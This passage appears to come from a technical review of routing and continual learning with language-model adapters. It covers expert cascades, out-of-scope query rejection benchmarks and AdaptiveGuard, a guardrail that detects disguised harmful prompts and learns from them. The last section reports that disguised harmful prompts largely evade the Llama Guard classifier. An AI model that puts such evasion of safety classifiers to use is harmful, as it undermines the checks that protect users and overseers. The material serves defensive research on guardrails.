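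After all five tasks, the router chose the right adapter for 75.5% of inputs in movement generation and 78.3% in movement description. For sitting and standing, it was right only 67.5% of the time in both generation and description.

The system also sent up to 9.9% of inputs from a learned task to the base adapter. If errors were normally distributed, each cut-off should exclude only about 2.3% of its own task's inputs, and another autoencoder might still accept some of those. The rate was probably higher because the researchers computed the cut-offs from the autoencoders' own training data, on which errors tend to be lower than on new inputs. The experiment shows this drawback of the fallback but not its benefit, because the researchers don't report how often the system flagged inputs from unlearned tasks.

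Combining adapters made the descriptions much worse. In the version without a penalty on overlap between adapters, averaging the two best adapters' scores for each next word cut CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human descriptions, from 30.8 to 0.3. Merging the adapters' weights instead gave 17.5. The averaging version used a simpler method to generate text, so the comparison is not entirely fair. However, averaging raised the accuracy of predicting the next word, given a correct beginning, from 48.8% to 51.8%, so the drop in description quality could not be detected from that measure alone.

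### Experts that decide in turn

*SEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model one adapter, or "expert", per task and routes questions without a separate router. Each expert learns to start its output with a positive marker for questions from its own task and a negative marker for replayed questions from earlier tasks. A new question goes to the newest expert first. If the expert produces the positive marker, it also writes the answer. If it produces the negative marker, the question moves to the next older expert. If it produces neither, the original model answers.

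With the language model Llama-2-7B and ten text tasks, SEE averaged 66.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 64.7. SEE also sent 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to the original model, but these questions may be unusually easy to recognise as new because they look quite different from the ten tasks.

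Those results used 10% of the questions from earlier tasks as negative examples. The researchers then replaced them with the same number of unrelated instructions:

| Negative examples | Exam questions sent to the original model (%) | Routing F1 on learned tasks (%) | ROUGE-L on learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed questions | 99.7 | 99.8 | 66.2 |
| Unrelated instructions | 99.6 | 47.2 | 46.4 |

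The system needed replay to choose among learned tasks, but not to recognise exam questions. Without replay, the newer experts answered questions from older tasks, probably because they had never learned to reject them. This misrouting lowered ROUGE-L by about 20 points.

*CARL-CXR* (2026) reports a similar failure with adapters for two collections of chest X-rays. Without replay, its trained selector sent nearly all images to the newer task. Routing by cosine similarity to task prototypes had the opposite bias, with 88% of images from the first collection routed correctly but only 11% from the second. A rule based on the confidence of each task's classifier correctly routed 66% of images from the first collection and 65% from the second.

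Having the experts decide one after another also takes time. For ten experts and an answer of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds 29%, assuming that the first token takes ten times as long as each later one. But they made an algebra error when simplifying their formula. If the first token takes one unit of time, a single model needs 1 + 6.4 = 7.4 units. SEE consults 5.5 experts on average, so it needs 5.5 + 6.4 = 11.9 units, or 61% more. For a 512-token answer, the increase is about 9%.

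### Rejecting questions outside a service's scope

Some services should reject questions outside their scope instead of passing them to a general model. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) introduces GQR-Bench, a benchmark in which a router must send questions about law, finance and health to the right destination and reject everything else. In practice, the destinations could include specialised language models, rule-based systems and people.

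The training data contain about 9,600 questions per domain and no novel examples. The novel test inputs come from seven datasets, which include abusive text in English, Danish and Slovak, general-knowledge questions and questions about machine learning. The three domains stay the same, so this does not test continual learning, but a continual learner would face the same decision after each task.

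| Router | Known questions routed correctly (%) | Novel inputs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| WideMLP, cut-off 0.99 | 84.5 | 91.3 |
| WideMLP, cut-off 0.75 | 93.7 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT, cut-off 0.99 | 99.9 | 19.7 |

The first three routers are language models that follow a written prompt. WideMLP is a small network that classifies a question by the words it contains and rejects it if no domain's probability reaches the cut-off. WideMLP took about 4 milliseconds per question, compared with 63 for Llama 3.1 8B and 667 for GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers accessed over the internet. ModernBERT, a larger text classifier, was almost perfect on known questions but accepted most novel ones, even with a cut-off of 0.99.

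GQR-Bench ranks routers by the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which gives WideMLP a higher score at its stricter cut-off. In use, the best cut-off depends on how common novel questions are and how harmful each type of error is. If 10 of 1,000 questions are novel, moving the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.99 catches about two more of them but rejects about 91 known questions that would have been routed correctly. This is worthwhile only if accepting a novel question is about 50 times as harmful as failing to route a known one. If half the questions were novel, the stricter cut-off would be better even if the two errors were equally harmful.

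Rejection rates also depend on the kind of novelty. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini rejected only about 46% of the machine-learning questions, while WideMLP with the stricter cut-off rejected 94%. This test had only 128 questions, and the language models are small ones from 2024. Llama Guard, a family of models trained to detect unsafe content, rejected none of these questions, presumably because questions outside a service's scope can still be harmless.

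All three domains shared one cut-off. Šléher and colleagues cite earlier work on text classification in which separate cut-offs for each class worked no better than a well-chosen shared one.

### Learning from flagged prompts

Flagged inputs can also become training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to guardrails, which check prompts before they reach a language model. In the paper's tests, the 8B version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% to 50% after the researchers disguised them in three ways.

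AdaptiveGuard is a small language model, GPT-2, trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's features to the nearer of the two class averages and flags the prompt if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the flagged prompts.

The researchers tested detection on 1,050 disguised harmful prompts of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some harmful. The detector caught 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. It had already been trained on about 17,000 other disguised prompts as examples of unfamiliar input.

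The 96.8% also depends on a test set in which about half the prompts were novel. The figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, although the cut-off excluded only 1% of the training data. At that rate, if 1% of incoming prompts were novel, about 22% of its flags would be correct.

The guardrail learned quickly from the flags. The researchers updated it with one prompt at a time and tested it on 50 other prompts of the same kind. It reached its best performance after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. They also updated a single model on all ten kinds in turn, testing it on each kind after training on that kind, and it blocked every test prompt. The F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% when the researchers updated all the weights instead of an adapter.

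These updates used only harmful, disguised prompts that the detector had correctly flagged. In practice, many flags would be mistakes, and labelling every flagged prompt "unsafe" could teach the guardrail to block legitimate requests. This would resemble the contaminated updates described earlier. Someone would have to check the labels, so false alarms would still take time to review.

Yang and colleagues note that the right cut-off depends on how much risk an application can tolerate. The updates may also cause representation drift, which would make the cut-off outdated. The experiments measured how well the updated guardrail classified prompts, but did not test whether its detector could still recognise the next unfamiliar kind of prompt.
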